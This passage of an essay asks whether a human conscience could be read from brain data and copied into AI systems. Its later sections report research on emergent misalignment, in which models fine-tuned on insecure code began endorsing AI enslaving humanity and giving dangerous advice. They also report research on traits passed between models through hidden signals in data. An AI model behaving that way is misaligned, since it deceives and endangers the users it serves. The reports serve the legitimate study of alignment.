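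A more basic problem is that stimulation could have widened the gap by making money more attractive, without changing anyone's view of honesty. The researchers could check this with a non-moral temptation, such as offering dieters cake and then asking them to rate another dieter who eats some. If stimulation also widened the gap between what dieters eat and what they think a dieter should eat, it would be affecting self-consistency or temptation in general.

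PsyPost suggests that understanding these networks could help programmers build AI systems that make consistent ethical choices. But a programmer can test for this kind of inconsistency without a brain scan, by giving a system the same case twice, once as its own decision and once as somebody else's. Consistency also isn't enough to make a system moral, since a man who lies whenever it benefits him, and thinks everyone else should too, would pass this test.

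### When the damage also affects other choices

People with damage to the vmPFC have trouble with non-moral choices as well as moral ones. They mishandle offers of money and ignore the future harms of their own decisions. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that they can also lose feelings such as pity, shame and guilt. Their moral trouble seems to be part of a wider difficulty in using what they know to make decisions. This is evidence against calling the vmPFC a moral region, since losing such a region should disturb moral choices but leave similar non-moral choices intact.

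If the woman who found the wallet had this damage, she would probably still say that keeping it is theft, but that belief might influence her much less than the cash inside. Knowing that she can't afford a holiday might have just as little influence on whether she books one. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* gives a reason to expect this, since it describes a single valuation system for both moral and non-moral values.

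Disrupting the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) removes some of the information about other people's minds that moral judgement uses. People need the same information to play poker or buy a present. Losing the hippocampus makes it harder to imagine what will happen, whether the subject is a runaway train or next week's dinner. In each case, a function that isn't specific to morality explains the moral symptoms reasonably well.

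Defenders of a moral region can reasonably reply that strokes and tumours destroy large areas, so losing moral and other abilities together doesn't prove that both depend on the same cells. If the vmPFC contained a few moral cells too scattered for a scanner to pick out, natural damage would nearly always destroy them along with the cells around them, and patients would show the same symptoms they do now. Lesion studies can't rule this out, but there is no positive evidence that such cells exist. Anyone who wanted to copy them would also first have to distinguish them from the surrounding cells, which can't be done by studying strokes or by placing an electrode on the scalp.

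## Whether brain measurements can yield a program

If damage to one part of the brain took away a patient's moral judgement and nothing else, an engineer would know which part to copy but would still have to find out what it had been doing. The readability claim is that researchers can find this out.

### What, how and in what material

The neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels at which someone can understand a system that processes information. The woman who found the wallet can illustrate them:

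- The computational level is the problem the system solves. Her brain takes in the facts about the wallet and produces a verdict on keeping it.
- The algorithmic level is the procedure. She might go through something like Mikhail's five steps, or she might compare the wallet with a case she remembers.
- The implementation level is the physical machinery, meaning the particular neurons, connections and chemicals that carry out the procedure.

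Different procedures can give the same verdict, and one procedure can run in different materials. An engineer who wants to copy the brain's method needs to know its procedure, which is described at the algorithmic level. Surveys of people's verdicts bear mainly on the computational level, and scanners measure the implementation, so researchers have to infer the procedure from one or the other.

The brain's procedure is worth having only if it gives better answers than a substitute such as Delphi in situations where nobody has collected people's moral judgments.

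*NeuroAI for AI Safety* sorts its proposals by these levels and says that no single level is likely to be enough. It is hard to predict which properties of the brain matter for safety, so an engineer who copies only the procedure may leave out something important. Copying all the physical detail would avoid that risk, but according to the paper it would probably take many years and waste a great deal of computing power.

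### A chip that neuroscience could not explain

Neuroscientists can seldom check whether they have found the brain's procedure, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the field's standard methods on something that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. It was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it, record everything it did and remove any part. They studied it while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

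They began with lesions, removing one transistor at a time. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and a game may or may not need a particular one while it starts up. A careless researcher could have wrongly concluded that one of them was dedicated to Donkey Kong.

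The other methods also gave orderly results.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen | A few transistors that strongly "preferred" certain levels | They don't directly control brightness |
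| Averaging activity over small areas, roughly as fMRI does | Rhythms that differed from area to area | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Using one area's past activity to predict another's | Some real influences between areas | It also missed an obvious one |
| Reducing all the activity to a few shared signals | The chip's clock, and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both are real, but they don't explain how the chip processes information |

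Jonas and Kording agree that a brain is not a chip, but many of the differences they list make the brain harder to understand, since neurons are noisier and more varied than transistors and have far more inputs. A stronger objection to their study is that they made failure likely by using classic methods on a narrow range of behaviour. They say that removing transistors could have revealed more if the chip had repeated one sum over and over. Neuroscientists try to isolate a single process in that way, but they haven't managed it for moral judgement. Even Zhu's paired pictures did not separate moral thought from thought about people.

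The study shows that methods like these can produce repeatable, scientific-looking results about a system without revealing how it works. A good map of moral activity in the brain is therefore not evidence that a program is close. The study doesn't show that reading a procedure from a brain is impossible.

Jonas and Kording also mention a demanding standard for understanding a brain region, which is being able to describe its inputs, its outputs and what happens in between accurately enough to replace it with an artificial part. Copying a conscience would require meeting that standard. Some engineers are trying to build such replacements for the senses and for memory, where it is at least fairly clear what the part should do.

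### A price for other people's pain

Researchers can also start from people's choices and look for an equation that predicts them. The psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues give people the kind of choice that the dementia patients faced, between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer, but with real shocks for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe the formula that fitted these choices best:

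V = (1 − k) × extra money − k × extra shocks

V is the value of the more harmful option compared with the less harmful one. The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how averse the person is to causing pain, and each person has one k for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to strangers. Someone with a k of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, while someone with a k close to 1 would turn down a large sum to avoid a single shock.

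A second formula turns V into the probability that the person takes the deal:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βV))

β measures how consistently the person follows their own values. Suppose β is 1 and the deal is an extra £10 for five extra shocks to a stranger. *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* uses a k of 0.2 for a simulated antisocial person and 0.8 for a prosocial one.

| | k = 0.2 | k = 0.8 |
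|---|---|---|
| Value of the deal | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 |
| Chance of accepting | 99.9% | 12% |
| Break-even price per shock | £0.25 | £4 |

V equals zero at the break-even price, which is k ÷ (1 − k). Raising k from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore increases the break-even price of a stranger's pain sixteenfold, from 0.25 to 4.

The formula predicts choices well. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), a version with an extra term for people's dislike of losses correctly predicted 84% of choices in one experiment and 85% in another. In several experiments, people on average also wanted more money to shock a stranger than to be shocked themselves.

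A programmer could put this formula into an AI system in a minute or two, and few results in the neuroscience of morality are as easy to turn into a program. But it leaves a lot unexplained, including why a person's k is high or low. A person may have a high k because they care a lot about a stranger's pain, or because they value money less when they earn it by hurting somebody. These are different procedures, but both can produce the same choices.

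Brain scans helped to decide between them. According to Yu and colleagues, people who were especially reluctant to harm others showed a weaker response in the dorsal striatum, part of the brain's valuation network, to money gained by shocking a stranger than to money gained by shocking themselves. No area's response to pain tracked their reluctance. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps represent norms, rose with the amount of blame that other participants attached to a choice. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral norms make selfish acts less tempting, so people don't constantly have to hold themselves back.

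If that is right, people don't work like the Jiminy Cricket program, which leaves the temptation in place. The striatum finding is close to the best example of brain measurements revealing something about a moral procedure that choices alone could not. It also avoids the weakest kind of reverse inference, because the model predicts in advance how activity should vary from one choice to the next. But the evidence is correlational, and the scans only helped the researchers choose between two explanations they already had.

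The value of k also differs between gains and losses. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, a 2025 study, estimated it separately for each. People's extra reluctance to harm strangers disappeared when they could cause shocks to avoid losing money instead of to gain it. A programmer can add a second k to handle this, but the formula doesn't explain why one is needed.

The formula also applies only after most of the moral judgments have been made. The experimenters have already decided that shocks are the harm, counted them, and told everyone involved who will receive them. The wallet case has no such figures, and the formula has no terms for ownership or promises. The formula is not specific to morality either, since it would work just as well for someone trading money against hours of boredom. Yu and colleagues used a related model to describe how people judge the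 skill of basketball players. They caution that a model can fit the data well without being the right one.

Because k comes from people's choices, an engineer can use it without a brain scanner, but has to decide whose k to use.

### Reading intentions in the right TPJ

Decoding means trying to infer from brain activity what information a region contains. *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions* (Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues, 2013) looked for the difference between deliberate and accidental harm. People in a scanner read short stories, some of which came in versions that differed in what the person causing the harm knew. In one, you serve peanuts to a cousin who is allergic to them, and you either know about the allergy or don't.

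The researchers worked as follows:

1. They located each person's right TPJ with a separate task about other people's beliefs.
2. They divided the scans into two halves and measured the activity of every small cube of tissue in the area, which gave a spatial pattern for each kind of story.
3. They correlated the patterns from one half with those from the other.
4. They checked whether deliberate harms resembled other deliberate harms more than they resembled accidents, and likewise for accidents.

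Across three experiments with 53 people, the patterns were more alike for stories of the same kind than for stories of different kinds, with average correlations, on a transformed scale, of 0.96 and 0.81. None of the other areas examined for their role in thinking about minds showed this difference. People with more distinct patterns distinguished more sharply between deliberate and accidental harm in their moral judgements, with a correlation of 0.6 in the two experiments that asked for them.

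This is good evidence that the right TPJ holds information about intent, and it is more informative than a map of where activity rises and falls. But it is still far from a procedure. The researchers sorted the stories beforehand and then looked for a matching difference in the brain, much as Jonas and Kording found the chip's read–write signal because they knew it existed. The pattern doesn't show how the brain got from a sentence about peanuts to the conclusion that nobody meant any harm. It is also a difference between averages, so it can't be used to determine what a person thought of a single story.

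In the third experiment, participants answered true-or-false questions about the stories and made no moral judgements, yet the patterns still differed. The area may register intent whenever people follow a story, whether or not they go on to make a moral judgement. Koster-Hale and colleagues say that its activity represents "one input to moral judgment, rather than the judgment itself".

They also scanned 16 high-ability autistic adults and found no difference between the patterns for deliberate and accidental harm. These participants still blamed people much more for deliberate harm than for accidents, though the gap was a little smaller than usual. So either their brains kept the information somewhere else, or the scanner was too coarse to detect it. Either way, they made a moral distinction without showing the pattern an engineer would have copied.

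A program would need the other inputs too. Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017) found in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* that brain areas involved in empathy for pain help register how much harm an act did, even when nobody intended the harm. Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) mention other features the brain may have to represent, such as whether the wrongdoer harmed themselves or someone else.

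The program would then need a rule for combining these inputs, and the weight of each input seems to change with the situation. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, argue that people look for information about intentions when it is worth the effort and the social risk, and ignore it otherwise. When people do use it, they give more weight to signs that an act was unintentional if the wrongdoer is a relative than if it is a stranger. Even a perfect measurement of activity in the right TPJ would not reveal these weights.

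### Training language models on brain scans

If nobody can write out the brain's procedure, a neural network could perhaps learn it from the data. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes, among other things, that developers train AI systems partly on recordings of brain activity, so that the systems represent the world more as people do.

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained several small language models on people's moral verdicts about everyday situations, on brain scans, or on both. The scans came from *Moral judgments of intentional and accidental moral violations*, a public collection from 39 people who had read short scenarios and rated how wrong each act was. To train a model on a scan, they gave it the scenario and had it predict the activity in 1,024 parts of the brain.

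Adding brain scans to the training data did not reliably make the models better at predicting people's moral verdicts. RoBERTa-large averaged 79.0% on the standard test after training on verdicts alone and 80.6% after training on verdicts and scans. The largest model, DeBERTa, fell from 64.1% to 52.9%. Results varied so much between training runs that neither change means much.

They also asked whether the models had become more like the brain, and measured this with a brain score. They used a model's internal states to predict brain activity, then calculated the correlation between the prediction and the activity actually recorded for scenarios they had held back. A perfect prediction would score 1. DeBERTa did best:

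| Training | DeBERTa's average brain score |
|---|---|
| None beyond its original training on text | 0.271 |
| Moral verdicts | 0.266 |
| Verdicts and scans together | 0.273 |
| Verdicts, then scans | 0.264 |
| Scans, then verdicts | 0.237 |

The gain from 0.271 to 0.273 is negligible, since the scores had a standard deviation of almost 0.1. Even a score of 0.27 may have nothing to do with morality. Karpov and colleagues included visual areas as a control, and the models predicted activity there at least as well as in the areas linked to moral reasoning or to thinking about minds. The participants were all reading text off a screen, so the scores may partly reflect reading.

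One failure with small models and few scans doesn't rule out the method. The models were old designs even in 2024, with fewer than a billion adjustable numbers, and Karpov and colleagues call for larger datasets. They also cite a success in vision by Dapello and colleagues, who trained image-recognition software on recordings taken directly from macaque monkeys' neurons. The software then behaved more like people and was harder to fool with doctored pictures. Similar recordings would be hard to get for moral judgment, because researchers can't get a monkey to judge a broken promise and can rarely put electrodes into people.

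Sourati, Wu and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (September 2026), they reported that a language model specialised in one kind of thinking predicts activity best in the brain areas for that kind of thinking. They made "expert" versions of three models for six domains: sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract. Some experts received extra training on suitable text, while others were only told to concentrate on their domain. The researchers then compared the experts' predictions with brain scans of people listening to stories or reading.

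In all 18 combinations of model, method and set of scans, the matching experts ranked above chance in their own areas, and 12 of these results were individually statistically significant. When the researchers only gave a version of LLaMA instructions, each area's matching expert ranked first or second out of six. The researchers also tested control models, instructing one set to be experts in subjects such as the anatomy of zebra stripes and training another to write like pirates, but these did not produce comparable results.

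Specialising a model improved its predictions in some brain areas and not others, so overall accuracy across the brain hardly changed. An average can therefore hide real changes. This could explain Karpov's result, but the explanation is weak because his group also looked at particular areas.

Sourati and colleagues did not test a moral expert. A later study could easily do so by telling a model to concentrate on right and wrong, then comparing it with the social expert in the brain areas that imaging papers associate with the word "moral". The two would probably be hard to tell apart, because those areas largely overlap with the ones people use to think about other minds.

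The experts were also not trained on brain scans, which were used only for comparison. Their developers made them more like particular brain systems using text, or a single instruction. This suggests the models had already learned much of what these systems represent from ordinary writing, which weakens the case that an artificial conscience needs brain data.

A high brain score wouldn't reveal the procedure the brain uses, because two systems can contain similar information and use it differently. Even if an engineer successfully trained a language model on brain activity recorded during moral judgments, the model's procedure would be unreadable too. The model would have some value, because researchers can stop, copy and alter it as they please, but they would still have to extract a program from it.

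### Software with an amygdala

Some designers divide their software into parts named after brain regions. A system might have an "amygdala" that detects threats, a "prefrontal cortex" that plans and a "vmPFC" that weighs moral harms. Watson's superego is a milder case, because its makers only compare it with the vmPFC.

Naming part of a program after a brain region doesn't change what it does. A function that returns a number for danger will return the same number whether it is called "amygdala" or "alarm". In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized such names as "wishful mnemonics". He advised programmers to call the part something like G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it did what they claimed.

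Naming part of a program after a brain region can be informative if the designers also copied something specific from that region. A few researchers have built small simulations in which networks represent visual, emotional and decision-making areas, with connections modelled on those in the brain. These simulations reproduce some real anatomy, but only crudely and for very simple imaginary worlds.

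If a designer claims that a software component works like the vmPFC, removing it would be a good test. The removal should affect the software as vmPFC damage affects people, changing its answers to the footbridge dilemma but leaving it able to state moral norms. If the software instead crashes or becomes slightly worse at everything, the component does not work like the vmPFC.

LIDA, a software model of the human mind, is based on psychology instead of anatomy. Wallach, Franklin and Allen explain how it could handle moral choices in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*. LIDA follows global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes run at once and compete for attention. The winning process sends its contents to all the others, which then help select an action. LIDA repeats this cycle five to ten times a second, and a hard decision takes many cycles. In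 the wallet case, a feeling about the owner, a rule against theft and a thought about the rent might each win some of the cycles.

LIDA does copy a proposed mechanism, at Marr's algorithmic level, but the mechanism is for making decisions in general. Wallach and colleagues set out to show that many moral decisions need no other mechanism, and they deny that moral judgement comes from "one or two dedicated mechanisms". The rules, values and feelings that would make LIDA's choices moral are not part of the mechanism and have to come from its programmers or its experience.

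### Emulating the whole brain

An engineer could copy the whole brain without first working out how it produces moral judgements. An emulation would reproduce each neuron and connection in software and rely on moral judgements emerging as they do in the original. Jonas and Kording's simulated chip is an encouraging precedent, since it ran games correctly using little more than a complete wiring map.

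Simulating a microprocessor from its wiring map worked because every transistor works in the same known way. Neurons don't, and a wiring map leaves out much of what an engineer would need to know about them. Jonas and Kording list missing facts such as which chemical each connection uses, which channels let electrical charge through and how strongly a connection responds to a given signal. Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but they still can't predict everything the worm will do.

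Maps have grown much larger since then. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing roughly 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The team had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was alive, which provides some of the information missing from a wiring map alone. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and more than a million times the volume of the mapped mouse tissue.

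These maps also come from dead tissue, which researchers cut into extremely thin slices and photograph. A map of the wallet finder's brain would show how her neurons were connected on one day but not how those connections change as she learns, and an emulation that couldn't learn would soon be out of date.

If engineers solved all this, the emulation would judge the wallet as she does, but nobody would know how. They would have succeeded without proving the readability claim, just as someone can play Donkey Kong on the simulated chip without knowing what a transistor is.

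Emulating a person's whole brain would also mean giving up the idea of a separate moral module. The emulation would contain her memories, temper and fears along with her conscience, and nobody could say which connections belong to which. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* favors copying selected properties of the brain, partly to avoid reproducing human weaknesses, but that brings back the problem of reading those properties from brain measurements. To use the emulation as a conscience, an engineer would have to show it each action that an AI system proposed and ask for its opinion, which amounts to supervision by a simulated human.

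The engineer might try to isolate moral judgement by deleting neurons from the emulation. Researchers could do far cleaner lesion studies this way than on any patient. But Jonas and Kording could delete any transistor from a much simpler system, and they still did not learn how it worked. If moral judgement draws on memory, imagination, valuation and an understanding of other people, as the evidence from patients suggests, the engineer would also have to stop deleting neurons quite early to preserve it.

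## Whether a copied part would work in another system

Suppose researchers found the mechanism that led the woman at the station to hand in the wallet, and a programmer wrote it as code. They would still have to establish the transfer claim, that the code would work outside a human being.

Suppose also that a company installs the code in the software that runs its warehouse, to stop the software from treating staff badly. The software then calculates that it could clear a backlog by cancelling the night shift's breaks. Whether the copied part blocks this plan depends largely on the input it receives from the rest of the software.

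### What the part would need from its host

In the woman's brain, the moral mechanism receives a scene with an owner who can be upset, a loss, and somebody who would be responsible for it. The warehouse software has worker numbers, picking rates and shift times. Nothing in those records represents a tired person, so the copied part would receive no input it could classify as harm. Someone would have to write a program that turned shift records into people, injuries and intentions, which is the work Mikhail's procedure does before it applies any moral rule.

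A language model would be a better host, because it has learned usable concepts of people, harm and intention from text. But the woman's concept of an owner is a pattern of firing in her neurons, while the model's is a pattern of numbers in a network with a different structure. An engineer would have to match the two sets of concepts before the copied part could use the model's.

The copied part would also depend on the host system's predictions. If the warehouse software predicted that workers without breaks would finish early and go home happy, a perfect copy of the woman's conscience would approve the plan. Very good predictions could also cause problems. The woman considers two or three consequences of keeping the wallet, but software that manages a fleet of lorries might calculate that each delivery slightly raises the chance of a fatal crash. A copied conscience that had never received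 such small probabilities might forbid every delivery or ignore the risks altogether.

The verdict also has to affect what the host does. Patients with vmPFC damage can know that an act is wrong and do it anyway. An engineer can avoid this by letting the part veto plans, but it can veto only those the host has already proposed. The woman's concern for honesty probably also affects which plans occur to her. The warehouse software would keep proposing plans until the part failed to veto a harmful one.

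Finally, the woman's mechanism works as it does partly because other people spent years reacting to what she did as she grew up. Patricia Churchland's account of conscience explains why those reactions matter.

### Attachment first, norms later

Churchland's book *Conscience*, quoted in The Next Web's *Can AI develop a sense of right and wrong?* (2020), defines conscience as "an individual's judgment about what is normally right or wrong". She adds that this judgment typically reflects the standards of a group the person feels attached to. That attachment is essential to her theory. Publishers Weekly's review of the book, also titled *Conscience*, gives her formula as "Attachment begets caring; caring begets conscience."

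She explained the steps to the physicist Sean Carroll on his podcast. About 250 million years ago, some animals became warm-blooded, which let them feed at night. They needed far more food than cold-blooded animals, so being clever helped them survive, and mammals evolved a cortex that could learn a great deal. A brain that learns so much has to be immature at birth, so a mammal's young would die without care, whereas a salamander can lay her eggs and leave. Evolution therefore modified the old circuits for looking after oneself, so that a mother felt pain when her infants were away or crying and pleasure when they were close and warm. In some species, this care later extended to mates, relatives and friends.

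Churchland's autobiographical essay, *Patricia Smith Churchland*, describes social attachment as the neural platform for moral norms that people learn after birth. Her lecture slides (Churchland, 2017) credit Darwin with a similar account, whose ingredients are social instincts, habits and skills, and reason.

If she is right, an engineer who copied the woman's finished conscience would get the norms without the attachments that gave her a reason to learn them. The norms might work for a while, but when the warehouse changed its customs or its staff began to object to something new, nothing in the software would motivate it to adjust.

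Churchland leaves open whether a machine would need a mammal's biology. She told The Next Web that feelings of reward are essential for animals to learn about their surroundings, but may not be for artificial networks: "We just don't know." She was more doubtful about uploading a mind to a computer, telling Carroll that she couldn't see how anyone could do it at this stage, because bonding depends on oxytocin, vasopressin and the brain's own opioids and cannabinoids, as well as on which neurons connect to which.

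Biologists have moved pieces of this chemistry from one kind of animal to another, a rare test of transfer in living brains. Unlike meadow voles, prairie voles mate for life, and they have more vasopressin receptors in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward system. *Introduction of the human AVPR1A gene substantially alters brain receptor expression patterns* (Charles, Sakurai and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in which researchers used a virus to add receptors to this region in meadow voles. The animals then formed preferences for a particular partner.

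That was a striking success, but the meadow vole was an almost ideal host because it already has vasopressin, a reward system and the ability to recognise another vole. Other transfers gave more mixed results. Charles and colleagues put the human version of the receptor gene into mice, along with a long stretch of the surrounding DNA. The mice spent more time sniffing, grooming and following a stranger, but in other tests they were no more inclined to approach other mice or to prefer new ones. The receptors appeared in many of the places where primates have them, but not in the lateral septum, where humans and macaques have them. In an earlier experiment, researchers replaced only a short piece of DNA next to the mouse's own gene with the prairie vole's version, and the receptors stayed largely where mice normally have them.

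The same receptor can even have opposite effects in different animals. Mice without it interact less with other mice, but blocking it in rats can make them more sociable, probably by reducing their anxiety.

Churchland told Carroll that the vole research first persuaded her that morality had a biological explanation. Some of that research now looks less simple. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* (Berendzen and Manoli, 2022) reports that drugs that block oxytocin in adult prairie voles disrupt pair bonding, but voles genetically engineered to lack the oxytocin receptor still bonded with a partner after a week together. Other genes may have compensated as the animals developed, or oxytocin may adjust a bonding circuit that can develop without it. These findings don't refute Churchland's larger claim that conscience grows out of attachment, but they make it harder to say which part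 an engineer would have to copy to reproduce attachment.

### A puddle in a different hole

A reader of *Neuroscience and Alignment* objected to Baker's plan to take human values from the brain. The reader compared the brain's moral reasoning to a puddle, which fits its hole because the hole shaped it. In the same way, the reader argued, moral reasoning is shaped throughout life by the surrounding society and by physical limits, such as the size of a human head. If someone moved the reader's own decision-making into a brain 357 times larger, it might no longer fit.

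For example, most people think it is fine to glance at a stranger on a station platform. Software that watched and remembered every stranger on every platform could follow the same rule, since each glance would be harmless by itself. The rule protects privacy among people because they see little and forget most of it, so nobody had to write those limits into it.

Baker replied that even if something were lost in the copying, most people would find it hard to lose the drive not to kill their friends and family for the sake of "meaningless squiggles". He also thought the problem was technical, because researchers would have to learn what does and doesn't determine a person's values but wouldn't have to settle what justice is.

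The first part of the reply is reassuring only about extreme cases, and it assumes the host has friends and family. The woman's reluctance to hurt her brother depends on her having grown up with him. Without that history, the copied drive would protect nobody until the host formed attachments of its own.

The second part underestimates the philosophy involved. Suppose the enlarged mind stops favouring its own children over strangers. Researchers might be able to identify exactly which change in the host caused this, but they couldn't decide whether to reverse it without first judging whether the new behaviour was damage or an improvement.

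### Restraint among equals

Readers of Berg's proposal pointed out that people evolved, and still live, among many others about as powerful as they are. Someone who cheats or bullies can expect the others to retaliate or refuse to cooperate. Human kindness may look stable only because of these surroundings. People often behave worse when they have much more power than those they deal with. Several readers cited the saying that power corrupts, and one mentioned how people treat animals that aren't pets.

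This objection would apply even to a faithful copy. A conscience that had worked for forty years in a shop assistant might fail in a system that nobody could punish.

Berg had partly anticipated the objection. He relied on what alignment researchers call orthogonality, the idea that intelligence and goals can vary independently. If so, making an agent more intelligent shouldn't generally change its values. He added that intelligence has no meaningful correlation with prosocial behaviour in people, although some studies find a weak positive one, and that very clever people help others much as most people do.

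Berg needs a stronger claim than orthogonality, which implies that a very intelligent agent could have kind goals, not that a particular set of kind goals would survive a large increase in intelligence. As a reader noted, the differences in intelligence between people are tiny compared with the increase at issue. Berg's evidence also concerns intelligence, whereas the objection concerns power. People can differ in intelligence without differing in power, as when two shop assistants, one much more intelligent than the other, can both lose their jobs for stealing.

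Some rulers whom nobody could restrain have been benevolent, and others have not. One of the readers who had doubted Berg came to think that good behaviour depends partly on character and partly on being kept in check. Another suggested training artificial agents together, giving some of them far more computing power than others, and seeing whether the stronger ones still treat the weaker ones well. Researchers could then adjust the copied instincts until the good behaviour was stable. This is a sensible test, although it could cover only the differences in power that a laboratory can create.

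### Drives that arrive incomplete

A copy may also leave something out. A reader asked Byrnes whether it was dangerous to publish a reward function for human social instincts, because a careless developer might install it and assume nothing else was needed. The result could be worse than an AI that ignored people, because a system with a distorted interest in people might keep them alive in conditions they hated.

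Byrnes takes the risk seriously but expects that publishing would reduce it overall. He thinks developers will give powerful AI systems some distorted version of human motives whatever he does, so he would rather they had good tools. He accepts that reasonable people could disagree. He also notes that social instincts supply motives rather than skill, since a high-functioning sociopath lacks them but can still handle people expertly. An incomplete copy would therefore be hard to detect, because a system that lacked half the instincts could still be charming in a test.

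Sympathy is an example of what can go wrong. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* lists five ways a person can fail to feel sympathy for someone who is suffering. The warehouse examples in the table are invented.

| How sympathy fails in a person | What might happen in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| They aren't thinking about the sufferer | The software plans by parcel and never considers the packers |
| They don't register the sufferer as a person | A packer appears only as a number |
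| They see the sufferer as an enemy | A packer who organises a strike counts as an obstacle |
| They see the sufferer as unimportant | Temporary staff get very little weight |
| They think the sufferer is doing well | A packer smiles because the supervisor is watching |

If an engineer removed the circuit's enemy setting, as Byrnes suggests, only the third failure would go away. The others need no hostility.

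Looking away from someone's suffering relieves the discomfort of sympathy, so Byrnes finds it puzzling that anyone keeps looking. He explains this partly by Approval Reward, which makes people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion. He also mentions love, a general interest in other people, and anxiety that holds people's attention against their will. A developer who copied only sympathy would leave these out and might create a system that learned not to notice suffering.

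If the sympathy does work, anyone who knows that the agent cares about their feelings can exploit it by displaying the right ones. A packer who was good at looking miserable might get longer breaks than one who was exhausted but didn't show it.

### When narrow training changes a whole model

Researchers can test whether good conduct is separable in an artificial network by changing one habit and measuring what else changes. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they first reported in February 2025. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer containing code with an undisclosed security flaw.

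The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, and did so more than 80% of the time. But its answers to harmless questions unrelated to programming also changed. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity, gave illegal or dangerous advice, or praised the Nazis. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

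Their control experiments help to explain the effect:

- Training on secure code did not produce it.
- Training on the same insecure code did not produce it either, if the user had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class.
- Training a model to comply with harmful requests made it comply, but did not make it broadly malicious.

The second control is the most informative, because the code was identical. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depended on the intention the examples implied. Along with the dangerous code, the model seems to have learned the character of an assistant that would secretly give it to people. Such an assistant might also give them dangerous medical advice.

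The third control shows that good conduct in these models has separable parts, apparently including refusal of harmful requests and goodwill toward the user, though these may not be the parts an engineer would choose. The models that had learned to write insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while the models that had learned to comply with such requests didn't turn against their users.

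In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the character inside four open models, using a method that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler features. The harmful training had strengthened features connected with deception, manipulation and sarcasm. When the researchers strengthened single features in well-behaved models, up to 62% of the answers became misaligned. Adjusting features in the misaligned models restored almost normal behavior. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

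*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation by identifying the relevant pattern before any harmful training. On this view, the model already contains a villainous persona, and a small amount of training is enough to bring it out.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training wears away the good behaviour that developers had added. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had not yet been trained to behave well. They treat their figures for that model with caution, though, because an answer that contains malicious code may reflect the trained habit rather than a new one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises the search for internal features for depending too much on subjective definitions, and questions whether such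 broad effects are surprising, given how the original model represents the training examples. There is also some dispute about how robust the effect and its repair are.

If the character explanation is right, adjusting one feature can change how morally a model behaves. That feature is closer to a separable moral part than anything researchers have found in a brain. But adjusting it changes the model's whole character, including how it writes code and what it writes about history, and the feature doesn't contain a procedure for telling right from wrong. It would also be useless in a network that had not already learned to represent both a decent assistant and a villain, just as extra receptors would be useless in a vole without a reward system.

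In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits could transfer from one network to another. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it produce lists of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, though the lists contained only numbers. Misalignment spread in the same way. When the teacher had emergent misalignment, about 10% of the student's answers were misaligned, even after the researchers had removed 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the lists.

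This worked only when teacher and student had started from the same base model or closely matched ones. A network is a very long list of adjustable numbers, and training the teacher shifts them slightly. When a student that started with the same numbers learns to imitate the teacher's output, on any subject, its numbers tend to shift in the same direction, so it picks up the teacher's other habits too. Cloud and colleagues proved this for a single small training step. A student that started with different numbers needs different shifts to imitate the same output, so it doesn't pick up the hidden habit.

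Developers can still teach moral verdicts to unrelated models by training them on text that states the verdicts. In the owl experiment, the training data did not state what was being taught and carried only traces of one network's internal changes. Those traces had no effect on a network with a different starting point, and a human brain and a language model have much less in common than two language models do.

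### Whose conscience to copy

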